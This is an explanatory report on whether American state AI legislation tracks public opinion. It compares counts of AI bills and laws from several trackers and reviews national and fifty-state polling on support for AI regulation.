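# Do American State AI Laws Follow Public Opinion, and How Quickly?

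## What "following public opinion" means and how a state makes a law

In the United States, both Congress and the fifty state legislatures can make laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general AI statute, but the states have enacted several hundred AI laws since 2019. *Technology Federalism*, a paper by Scott Kohler (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the states as "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress has been slow.

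Polls find large majorities of Americans in favour of regulating AI, but Congress has not acted and most state bills do not pass. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 145 of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker maintained by the government-relations firm MultiState. The count includes bills that subsidise AI, set up study committees or protect a "right to compute", as well as bills that restrict what companies may do. A legislature could therefore pass many AI laws and still disappoint a public that wants regulation, or reject many bills that few people wanted. Judging whether states follow public opinion therefore requires a definition of "following".

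### Responsiveness and congruence

Political scientists measure the link between opinion and policy in two ways. *Responsiveness* is how much policy changes when opinion changes, or how much it differs between states whose opinions differ. *Congruence* is whether a state's policy matches what most of its people want.

Researchers estimate responsiveness by fitting the line Y = α + βY* + e, where Y is the policy, Y* is what the public prefers and e is every other influence. The slope β is the responsiveness, and a slope of zero means that policy is unrelated to opinion. To measure congruence, researchers score each state 1 if its policy agrees with the majority and 0 if it doesn't, then average the scores.

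Responsiveness and congruence can differ sharply, and one can be high when the other is low. Suppose pollsters ask people in ten states whether companies should have to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and support is 55, 57, 59, 61, 63, 67, 69, 71, 73 and 75%. If only the three states with the most support enact the rule, each extra point of support goes with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in the chance of having the law, so responsiveness is high. Congruence is only 30%, because the other seven states lack a law that most of their people want. If all ten states enact the rule, congruence is 100% but responsiveness is zero, because the state with 75% support has the same law as the state with 55%.

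| States that enact the rule | Congruence | Responsiveness (β, per point of support) |
|---|---|---|
| The three with the most support | 30% | +0.055 |
| The three with the least support | 30% | −0.055 |
| All ten | 100% | 0 |
| None | 0% | 0 |

Where every state has a majority for a rule, responsiveness is zero both when every state has enacted it and when none has. Congruence is then the share of states that have enacted the rule. If 30% have, congruence is 30% whether support is strongest or weakest in those states, so it is a poor guide to why they acted and others did not.

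John Matsusaka (2025) makes the general argument in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* that neither measure implies the other. His simplest illustration is a state with a minimum wage of $11, whose citizens first want $10 and later want $11. A perfectly responsive government would match the one-dollar change and raise the wage to $12, a dollar more than citizens want. A government that did nothing would keep the wage at the $11 they now prefer.

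Matsusaka also tested whether responsiveness and congruence are correlated in practice. In 23 states, citizens can petition for a referendum on a law that the legislature has already approved, and some states publish the results by legislative district. He took 33 such laws in ten states and compared 4,192 legislators' votes with the referendum results in their districts. The votes matched the district majority 66% of the time, against the 50% that random voting would produce. He then calculated responsiveness and congruence for each law in each chamber, giving 66 pairs. Responsiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence (an R² of 0.006). Responsiveness was highest in the North Dakota senate's 2015 vote on a law to allow corporate dairy and swine farms, but senators voted with their districts only 35.6% of the time.

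These data are of limited use for AI because every law in the sample had passed a legislature and then provoked a petition. The sample therefore contains no popular bills that died in the legislature, as most AI bills do. The logical point does not depend on the sample, though, and the pattern in the first row of the table also appears in real policy. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) estimated state opinion on 39 policies and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority view only half the time.

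*Salience* is how much attention the public pays to an issue, as distinct from its opinion on the issue. A person may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules but never think about AI when voting, in which case a legislator risks little by letting an AI bill lapse. Lax and Phillips found that policy matches opinion more closely on salient issues, a result that *Democratic deficit on salient issues immigration and healthcare in the states* takes as its starting point. *Lag* is the time between a stated starting point, such as an event, a poll or a first bill, and a stated end point, such as signature or the date a duty begins to bind. Both points need to be stated because the choice can change the result. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and set its start for 2026, so the lag is much shorter when measured to enactment than to the date the duties begin.

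### What else could explain the pattern

If opinion drives AI law, the states with the most support for regulation should act first, and each state should do more after support there rises. Four other explanations make different predictions.

Party and ideology may shape state AI laws more than public opinion about AI does. If so, party control should predict action better than any AI poll, and Democratic and Republican states should write different kinds of law. Changes should follow elections, especially those that give one party a trifecta (the governorship and both chambers). Kohler observes that both red and blue states have acted on AI. This is evidence against the simplest version of this view, in which only one party's states act, but it leaves open whether the parties favour different kinds of AI law.

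Legislative capacity is the time, staff and expertise that a legislature has for writing laws. According to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*, nine states have full-time legislators, including California, New York and Illinois. If capacity matters most, these states should write more AI bills and pass them sooner, whatever their voters think, and small part-time legislatures should act later or borrow from other states.

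The interest-group explanation starts with low salience. When few voters follow an issue, the companies and associations with the most at stake face little competition for influence. States should then readily pass laws against harms that no organised group defends, and stall or dilute bills that impose costs on large firms. California's SB 1047 may be an example. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to write safety protocols and to be able to shut their models down. It passed the legislature over fierce opposition in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But Newsom also endorsed the bill's aims and promised to work on a replacement, so it is unclear from the veto alone how much was due to lobbying and how much to his own judgement.

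The last explanation is *policy diffusion*, the spread of a policy from one state to others through copying, learning, competition or shared advocates. It predicts that laws spread in waves, from a pioneer to states that resemble or border it, with wording that recurs from one statute to the next. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) followed three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of four channels: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition between nearby cities, imitation of larger cities, and coercion by state governments. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Smaller cities were worse at learning from others' experience and more likely to simply imitate. Because the study covers cities, and smoking rules had decades to spread, its findings are more useful for identifying channels to look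 for in state AI laws than for predicting how strong each will be. The motives that *Regulating AI* (2026) uses to classify state AI policy documents include one form of competition, the wish to lead other states in innovation, as well as the lack of federal oversight.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because they often apply to the same states. California has a Democratic trifecta, a full-time legislature, the headquarters of many AI companies and a history of setting standards that others copy, so an early AI law there fits nearly every explanation. Timing can also mislead, because legislatures that respond separately to the same new chatbot and the same federal inaction will pass laws at about the same time, much as if they had copied one another.

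Even a perfect match between opinion and law would not prove that a legislature followed opinion. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, a contribution to a debate among political scientists, points out that a third cause may produce both, such as an elite that shapes the parties' agendas and the media stories from which people form their views. A researcher would also need to show that opinion changed before the law did and rule out a common cause.

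### From filing to enforcement

A legislator starts the process by filing a bill in one chamber. The Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* describes a typical path. Chamber leaders send the bill to a committee, which may pass it, rewrite it, reject it or take no action. A rules committee then chooses which of the remaining bills the full chamber will debate, and it may also take no action. If the chamber passes the bill, the other chamber repeats the steps, and both must agree on one text before the bill goes to the governor.

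Most bills stall at some stage without being formally defeated, as MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* describes, and many never get a hearing. MultiState estimates that fewer than 15% of state bills become law on average. The Washington State Legislature passes a somewhat higher share, about 320 of the roughly 1,630 bills its members introduce each year. The low pass rate for AI bills is therefore close to normal, and on its own it is not a sign that legislators are resisting the public on AI. Bills that die without a vote also leave no roll call, which makes it hard to find out who stopped a popular bill.

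Governors may sign a bill, veto it or let the deadline pass. While the legislature is in session, they have between three days (Iowa) and 60 days (Illinois) to decide, according to *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates*, a table from the bill-tracking service LegiScan. In most states a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing. In a minority, the bill dies if the governor doesn't act on it after the session ends, which is called a pocket veto. MultiState counts eleven such states and LegiScan's table shows thirteen. Legislators can override an ordinary veto, which in Washington State takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

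An enacted law binds nobody until it takes effect. Legislators can write the date into the bill, sometimes years ahead so that agencies and businesses can prepare. If they don't, state rules set the date, and MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates* shows that these rules vary widely. July 1 is the most common default. Laws take effect on the following January 1 in California and Oregon, 90 days after the session ends in eight states including Texas and Washington, and on enactment in Delaware and Hawaii. Many states let lawmakers skip the wait for emergency bills, usually by a supermajority vote. Enforcement comes later still, once an agency or attorney general finds a violation and brings a case.

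### Sessions and the calendar

Most legislatures meet for only part of the year, which limits how quickly state laws can follow public opinion. Forty-six hold a regular session every year. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years, and Texas limits itself to 140 days in every two years. Some annual sessions are very short. The *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) lists New Mexico's 2026 session as running from January 20 to February 19. Sessions in Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania last most or all of the year.

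Deadlines within the session shorten the window further. In 2026, Florida required members to file all bills by January 13, the first day of its session, while California gave them until February 20, according to the chart in MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*. Many states also set a crossover deadline, by which a bill must pass its first chamber.

A bill that misses a deadline may get another chance. Most states group their annual sessions into two-year cycles, and in about half of them a bill from the first year carries over to the second. MultiState's chart marks 25 states that carried bills over from 2025 to 2026, though the count in its summary is 23. Elsewhere the sponsor has to file the bill again and start over. Carry-over also makes lags harder to count, because a bill that passes in March 2026 may have been filed in January 2025.

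Governors or legislatures can also call a special session, usually limited to stated purposes. Colorado held one on the budget and AI from August 21 to 26, 2025, according to NCSL's *2025 Legislative Session Calendar* (2025).

Without such a session, the delays can be long. If a harm from an AI product comes to light in California in January 2026, a legislator can file a bill by February 20, both chambers can pass it by August 31, the governor then has 30 days to act on it, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If the same harm comes to light in March, after the filing deadline, the bill must wait until 2027 and the law until January 2028, unless a sponsor can add the proposal to a bill already on file. In Texas, a bill responding to a harm that emerged in July 2025 would have to wait for the regular session in January 2027. If it passed at the end of the 140-day session, it would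 by default take effect around the end of August, 25 months after the harm, even if every legislator had supported it from the first day. A fair comparison of lags between states has to subtract the months when the legislature was not in session.

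## How many AI bills states write and how many become law

No government office keeps a register of AI bills, so every national total comes from an organisation that uses its own definition of one. For 2025, the totals range from 210 to 1,208.

### The yearly totals

The longest series comes from NCSL, the association of the state legislatures, whose annual lists of AI bills go back to 2019. VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, added up the lists for 2019 to 2024 and found 888 bills. Legislators introduced 286 in the first four years, 132 in 2023 (the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT), and 470 in 2024. VCU RISE counts 127 laws and 15 other approved measures over the six years but does not break them down by year. For 2025, an NCSL official quoted by PYMNTS gave totals of roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 laws. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026)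 gives NCSL's figures for 2026 as of late November.

MultiState's series starts in 2023. Its final figures for 2025 are in *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Its 2026 figure runs only to March and comes from a copy of its tracker page saved by Longterm Wiki. A third series, in *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID), gives yearly numbers of "core" bills, those whose main subject is AI.

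| Year | NCSL, introduced | NCSL, enacted | MultiState, introduced | MultiState, enacted | CAID, core bills introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 286 | – | – | – | 64 (2022 only) |
| 2023 | 132 | – | under 200 | – | 328 |
| 2024 | 470 | – | 635 | 99 | – |
| 2025 | about 1,000 | about 100 | 1,208 | 144 | 657 |
| 2026 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,561 (to March) | – | – |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of bills doubled in CAID's data but grew more than sixfold in MultiState's and more than sevenfold in NCSL's. CAID leaves out bills in which AI is a side issue, and those may have multiplied faster, which would explain part of the difference. But CAID counted 328 bills in 2023 under its narrow rule, while MultiState counted fewer than 200 under its broad one, which suggests that MultiState was missing bills in the early years. MultiState builds its list from the subjects its clients ask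 it to follow, so the list probably widened as more clients became interested in AI, and this may account for some of the sixfold rise.

### Why totals for the same year differ

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted 385 AI bills for 2025, about a third of the 1,136 that MultiState had counted by November. In its study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) say they tried to include every AI bill in the fifty states. They describe the 385 in one place as bills from the 2025 session and in another as bills from January 2023 to October 2025. If the longer period is correct, the gap between the two counts for 2025 is even wider.

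The two counts differ partly because they define AI bills differently. Denford and colleagues sorted their bills into three themes: protecting individuals, trustworthy information and systemic governance. MultiState also counts budget items, education grants, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, some of which fit none of those themes.

Brookings also seems to have missed laws that clearly fit its own definition. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) used the Brookings data as of June 27, 2025 and listed 53 bills on sexual images made without consent or depicting children, none of them enacted. Later that summer, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counted 301 bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). Of these, 68 had been signed, most of them against sexual deepfakes.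 Most legislatures had finished by the end of June, so the few weeks between the two counts cannot explain that many laws.

Other organisations deliberately count fewer bills. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection policy group, looks for bills that affect private companies' use of AI. Its report *The State of State AI* found 210 in 42 states. The Transparency Coalition (2025), which campaigns for disclosure rules, tracked nearly 600 bills and 73 laws by late October.

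| Counter, 2025 | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, final | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| NCSL | about 1,000 | about 100 | 10% |
| Transparency Coalition, October | nearly 600 | 73 | 12% |
| Dawson and colleagues, June | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | 10% |

The trackers' totals differ almost sixfold, but the share of bills enacted stays between 8 and 12%. The choice of tracker therefore matters a great deal for claims about how many AI bills there are, but hardly at all for claims about how hard they are to pass.

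Four counting rules also affect the numbers. The first is whether to count resolutions, which a legislature adopts without the governor's signature and which don't bind companies. VCU RISE's total includes 15 extra measures labeled "adopted", a term legislatures normally use for resolutions. Including them raises the approval rate for 2019 to 2024 from 14% to 16%.

In New York and several other states, legislators file the same text in both chambers as companion bills, so one law can start as two bills. MultiState counts New York's companions separately when they are introduced but as a single law once enacted, which lowers the apparent success rate. New York produced 128 of NCSL's 888 bills. Even if those were all companion pairs, removing the duplicates would raise the national approval rate only from 16% to about 17%.

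Carry-over has a larger effect, because a bill can count toward two years' totals if it stays alive into the next year or its sponsor files it again. This probably explains much of the gap between MultiState's count of 1,561 bills in March 2026 and the figure of just over 800 that Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) took from NCSL's tracker that month. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* cites estimates of at least 240 new bills by February 1, on top of many held over from the year before. Dividing a year's laws by its new bills therefore gives only an approximate chance of passage, because some of the laws began as bills a year earlier.

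Budget bills inflate counts of state AI laws. States have to pass budgets, and one line funding an AI course at a public university can put the whole budget on a list of AI laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, lists 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (16%), from 28 states, were budget or appropriations laws.

### How researchers in Denver sorted 1.45 million bills

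Most trackers rely on staff to decide, bill by bill, what to include. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) instead selected bills using a written rule, then examined what each bill would do. Both work at CAID, whose *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* documents their rule.

They first downloaded the files for every available legislative session from Plural Policy, a nonpartisan service that gathers bills from all fifty legislatures. The files contained about 1.45 million bills on all subjects. Each record includes a bill's number, title, sponsors and history, and its full text where the state provides it.

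They then searched titles and texts for about 128 word patterns in two tiers. A core bill names AI or a direct technical equivalent, such as "neural network", "deepfake" or "automated decision system". An adjacent bill deals mainly with something else, such as health insurance, but uses vocabulary specific to AI, such as "computer vision" or "reinforcement learning". To test the patterns, the team read and coded about 650 bills by hand and discarded 36 patterns that caught too many unrelated bills. The discarded words included "data", "bias", "token" and "temperature".

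Next they matched the results with NCSL's AI lists by state and bill number, after correcting for format differences such as "SB 123" and "S123". This left 3,124 AI bills, about one in every 460. A large language model then sorted each bill into one of three classes, and people checked its work. Regulatory bills made up 61.7%, or about 1,930. One in four was purely procedural, setting up a task force, study or report without creating substantive policy. The other 13% or so promoted AI.

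The written rule makes the count repeatable, and the same patterns cover every year, which no other series in the first table offers. The check against NCSL is less reassuring, because any filter would pass it. CAID's announcement of the tracker says that the filter captures all the bills that appear in both sources, but a bill that the filter missed would appear only in NCSL's list. The share of NCSL's bills that the filter found would be more informative. Plural Policy's data also lack a common measure of how far each bill got, so CAID takes that measure from NCSL. CAID's numbers are therefore better evidence of what legislators propose than of what they pass.

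The choice of tier can also greatly change a state's total. CAID found 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026, but AI was the main subject of only 38.

Langehennig and Roney's percentages describe bills, and the mix is different among those that become law. VCU RISE's topic counts for 2019 to 2024 allow a rough comparison. Legislatures approved 36 of 169 measures that set up studies or task forces (21%), 52 of 296 on government use of AI (18%) and 23 of 264 on private companies' use (9%). Measures on private companies' use were therefore less than half as likely to pass as those setting up studies or task forces. Some measures fall under several topics, so the groups overlap, but the difference is too large to come from that alone.

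### From 1,136 bills to 26 in 2025

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports that state legislators had introduced 1,136 AI bills in 2025 as of November 21, and that 136 of them had become law. That is 12%, although the report's text gives 10%. Only 26 of the 136 laws placed a specific duty on private companies that develop or use AI, which is 19% of the laws and 2.3% of the bills. All three final counts were slightly higher, with 28 laws placing duties on private companies, but the proportions barely changed.

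Of the other 110 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or spread them. Another 19 applied only to government agencies, such as a California law requiring police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. The last 26 imposed no duties. They created study groups, for example, or allowed tests of autonomous vehicles.

Deepfake bills also raise the overall success rate. In the summer 2025 count, 68 of 301 deepfake bills had become law, or 23%. MultiState put the rate for all 1,080 AI bills it was then tracking at under 11%. That leaves at most 50 laws from the 779 bills on other subjects, or about 6%, roughly half the overall rate.

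Many bills concern government rather than companies. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), a student project at the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, sorted NCSL's 2025 bills by theme and found 223 on government's own use and oversight of AI. Consumer protection was the next largest theme, with 113 bills, and another 91 concerned transparency and labelling. The project counted only 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes together, while MultiState counted 301 on deepfakes alone. Some of the 72 bills listed under child safety are probably about deepfakes too, but the two sources still disagree widely, and the Florida team calls its dataset preliminary.

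Hayden describes the 26 laws as those that "directly regulated AI companies", which slightly overstates their focus, since MultiState lists only ten of them as duties on developers, the firms that build AI systems. The other sixteen apply to deployers, the businesses that use AI in their work, such as health insurers, landlords and a food-delivery platform that must let its customers reach a human. The duties also vary in size. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while an Oregon law bars software from using the title of nurse. Each counts as one law, as does a Utah law that only postponed the expiry of an existing AI statute.

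Hayden found 33 laws with rules specific to developers or deployers in 12 states from 2023 to 2025. MultiState counted 26 laws in 13 states for 2025 alone, so Hayden must have applied a stricter test. The two counts therefore cannot be compared to show change from year to year.

### The 2026 sessions

According to NCSL, 280 of the 1,539 AI bills introduced in 2026 had become law by late November. That is 18%, up from 10 to 12% in 2025 and higher than the 15% MultiState gives as the upper end for state bills in general. If NCSL's figures are right, states enacted nearly three times as many AI laws as in 2025.

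The Center on Technology Policy at New York University, however, counted fewer AI laws by July 1 in 2026 (109) than in 2025 (121), according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by its director, Brennen (2026). It counted another 38 in the second half of 2025, bringing that year's total to 159. If the second half of 2026 adds as many, the year will end near 150. The centre counts laws on data centres separately, but it had counted only 28 of those by July, too few to close the gap with 280.

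The New York count is the better guide to the change between the years, because one team counted to the same date in both. NCSL's 2025 figure is a round number from a conference talk, and a broader definition or fuller records may account for some of the jump to 280. Texas and three other states also held no regular session in 2026 because it was an even-numbered year, and Texas alone had passed four of the 26 laws with private-sector duties in 2025. The national total could therefore fall slightly even if the states that did meet passed as many laws as before, or more. The evidence for a rise in bills introduced is stronger. NCSL's total grew by about half, and MultiState's count had exceeded its full 2025 total by March, though partly because of carried-over bills.

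NCSL's totals contain no equivalent of MultiState's 28, so the 2026 funnel lacks its last stage. In a review published on December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) reports that nearly every state with an active session introduced bills to regulate AI. It names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active on AI guardrails, but its announcement gives no number of bills or laws. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, offer a partial measure. Brennen counted two laws on them in 2025 and 14 by July 1, 2026, out of more than 100 bills. Most of the new laws build on the earlier two, in California and New York, which require operators to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to deal with the risk of self-harm. Duties on private companies therefore almost certainly grew in this area, though the overall number of laws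 may not have.

### Who counts, and what each count can measure

The people who publish these totals often benefit when the totals look large. CCIA represents technology companies and wants a single national approach, so a long list of differing state bills helps its case. Engine, which lobbies for startups, cites more than 1,500 bills in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* and warns that a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of rules. The Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, calls the volume remarkable and doubts that legislators have studied the costs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited 1,200 bills when he argued that the federal government should override state AI laws.

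On the other side, Hayden uses MultiState's figures of 136 laws, 26 of which impose duties, to argue that no such patchwork exists. The Consumer Federation of America, which defends state consumer laws, points out that most of the thousand-odd bills aren't substantive regulation. Both sides can be accurate, since one counts bills and the other counts binding laws. Hayden also treats the laws as evidence of what Americans want, but testing whether laws follow opinion requires measuring opinion separately, with polls.

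MultiState sells bill tracking, so it has reason to count AI bills broadly but no obvious reason to favour either side. NCSL works for the legislatures. The universities have less at stake but also fewer staff.

The three stages are different measures of whether states follow public opinion. The number of bills introduced measures legislators' attention, and VCU RISE also treats it that way. Filing a bill takes little effort, and legislators can file one that has no chance of passing. New York introduced 128 bills from 2019 to 2024, the most of any state, but approved only three. Maryland approved the most, 14.

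Not every AI law a state enacts adds regulation. In 2025 Colorado passed a law that only delayed its 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, and in 2026 it passed another that cut the act back. Both could add to a count of AI laws, even though they weakened the state's rules.

The number of laws that place duties on companies is the closest match to poll questions about whether companies should face rules on AI. This count takes the most work, because someone has to read each law and decide whom it binds and how heavily. Of the 26 laws MultiState counted for 2025, eight came from California and 18 from twelve other states, so 37 states had none. Numbers this small make it hard to compare states statistically, which is one reason researchers so often count bills instead.

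## What polls show people in each state want

Polls have found for years that most Americans worry about AI and want government to regulate it. There is much less evidence that AI affects how people vote, and less still on how opinion differs from one state to another. Concern about AI, support for regulating it and how important people consider the issue are separate measurements. A person can fear AI, for example, but distrust any government to control it.

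### National opinion since 2018

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Of these, 82% agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed. Each respondent also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13 that included data privacy, AI-assisted cyberattacks and bias in hiring. The average rating for each of the 13 fell between "somewhat" and "very" important.

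"Carefully managed" is a weak test of support for regulation, because people who want companies to do the managing can agree with it. More respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest (41%) than in the federal government (26%).

By 2025 pollsters were asking directly about government action. In April of that year, 69% of the 1,562 adults interviewed for the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, 15% disagreed and 16% had no opinion. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked nearly the same group of people a similar question twice in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% said in February and March that the government had done too little, and 68% said so in June and July. Both times,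 8% said it had done too much.

The three-point rise is within sampling error, even among the 1,241 people who answered Annenberg's survey both times. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a shift in opinion.

Concern about AI has grown more clearly than support for regulation. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share was 53% in Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. In the later poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% of adults were very concerned.

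Opinion on the pace of development has been steadier. About two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of 2,140 adults said development was too fast and only 8% said it was too slow. Most people do not want a complete halt. Offered four options in Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it.

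### Wording, sponsors and party

Support for regulation varies by more than 25 points between polls taken within a year of each other, and much of that difference comes from the wording. *Views of AI and data centers*, by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 60% favoured more regulation to limit AI's harm to society. *New Polling*, by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of advanced AI, found that 81% of likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation.

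| Pollster and date | Question | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | AI and robots need careful management | 82% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% |
| Navigator Research, December 2025 | There should be more regulation to limit AI's harm | 60% |
| AI Policy Institute, February 2026, eight states | Guardrails rather than no regulation | 81% |
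| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |

Fewer people say they want *more* regulation than exists now than say they prefer some regulation to none or support one reasonable-sounding rule. Annenberg also offered a middle answer, "about the right amount", which 22% chose. Quinnipiac's safety-standards question gives the most informative of the high figures because it mentions a downside, and only 9% were opposed.

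A poll's sponsor seems to affect its results less than its wording does. The AI Policy Institute has a reason to want a high number, but a university with no such reason got a higher one. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* shows how much wording can change the results within a single poll. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, commissioned the poll while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules. It found that 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but only 59% opposed putting the ban in the budget bill.

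The gap between the parties also depends on the question. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The AP-NORC question on the speed of development produced the same 22-point gap (76% and 54%). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But on Navigator's question about more regulation, the gap was only four points (63% and 59%). Democrats may be more willing to criticize the government's record while a Republican is president, which would widen the gap on Annenberg's question but not on questions about what the rules should be.

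In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement of its spring results, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the center, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking. Most people in both parties do want more regulation, but a gap of more than 20 points between them is not small. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found even less division in a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 with about 14,200 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Left-right ideology did not predict support for regulating AI, but they estimated this across all seven countries together, so there could still be a party gap in the United States.

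People who support regulation also do not necessarily want the states to do it. When Annenberg asked in the spring of 2026 which level of government should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. The share choosing the states was 15% among both Republicans and Democrats. When Common Sense Media let voters choose both levels, 73% did. In the Pew data, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Many people therefore want the federal government to lead but doubt that it can regulate AI well, so it is hard to say what they want their state legislature to do in the meantime.

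### How much AI matters to voters

A good way to measure AI's salience is to ask people an open-ended question about the country's most important problems and count how many mention AI. Most of the available questions are weaker measures because their wording already mentions AI.

Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Neither figure shows how AI ranks against the cost of living or health care, because people can call almost any serious subject important when they don't have to weigh it against others.

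Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, asked registered voters with children at home about their worries for their children's future. AI's effect on job prospects worried 38%, the same share as the country's political direction. More parents worried about health (51%), crime (50%), the quality of education (47%) and mental health (42%), and fewer about climate change (21%). AI was therefore a middling concern, though a high one for something most parents had barely heard of three years earlier.

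In the same poll, taken five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, Quinnipiac asked registered voters which party would do better on each of seven "top issues", including AI. On AI, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4 to 6% on the other six issues. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that month, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Voters with no preference between the parties on an issue are unlikely to choose a candidate because of it.

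Toscano and Stone used an experiment to estimate how a candidate's position on AI affects votes. They described a hypothetical candidate to each respondent, with the party and AI position chosen at random, and asked whether the position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for that person. Candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. The random assignment makes the comparison between positions sound, but respondents knew almost nothing else about the candidate, so the experiment probably overstates how much AI would count in a real election. Toscano and Stone also advise readers to take people's reports about switching votes "with a grain of salt".

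Attention to AI did not rise during the first half of 2026. In Annenberg's spring survey, 45% of respondents had heard, read or seen "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI, compared with 43% in the summer.

### The fifty-state survey

The best evidence on differences between states is a survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), which researchers at several universities run to poll all fifty states. Nearly 21,000 people answered it online between April 10 and June 5, 2025, according to Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*.

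The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) reports that in every state, more people worried about too little regulation of AI than about too much. But more than a third of respondents were unsure, and the researchers concluded that Americans had not formed settled views on the subject. Worry about too little oversight was most common in Missouri and Washington, and worry about government overreach was most common in New York and Tennessee. Each pair includes one state that voted Republican for president in 2024 and one that voted Democratic, and the researchers found no red-blue pattern in attitudes to regulation overall.

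The states were alike in other ways too. At least 40% of adults had used a major AI tool in every state except West Virginia, where 33% had. Majorities in all fifty expected AI to affect their jobs within five years. Expectations of change at work were highest in places such as California, New York, Massachusetts and Texas and lower from Iowa to West Virginia, according to the researchers' summary quoted by Price (2025) in *New Report*.

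The survey's title refers to federal regulation, so its answers may not apply to state law. A Tennessean who worries that the federal government will overregulate AI might be content for the state to regulate it.

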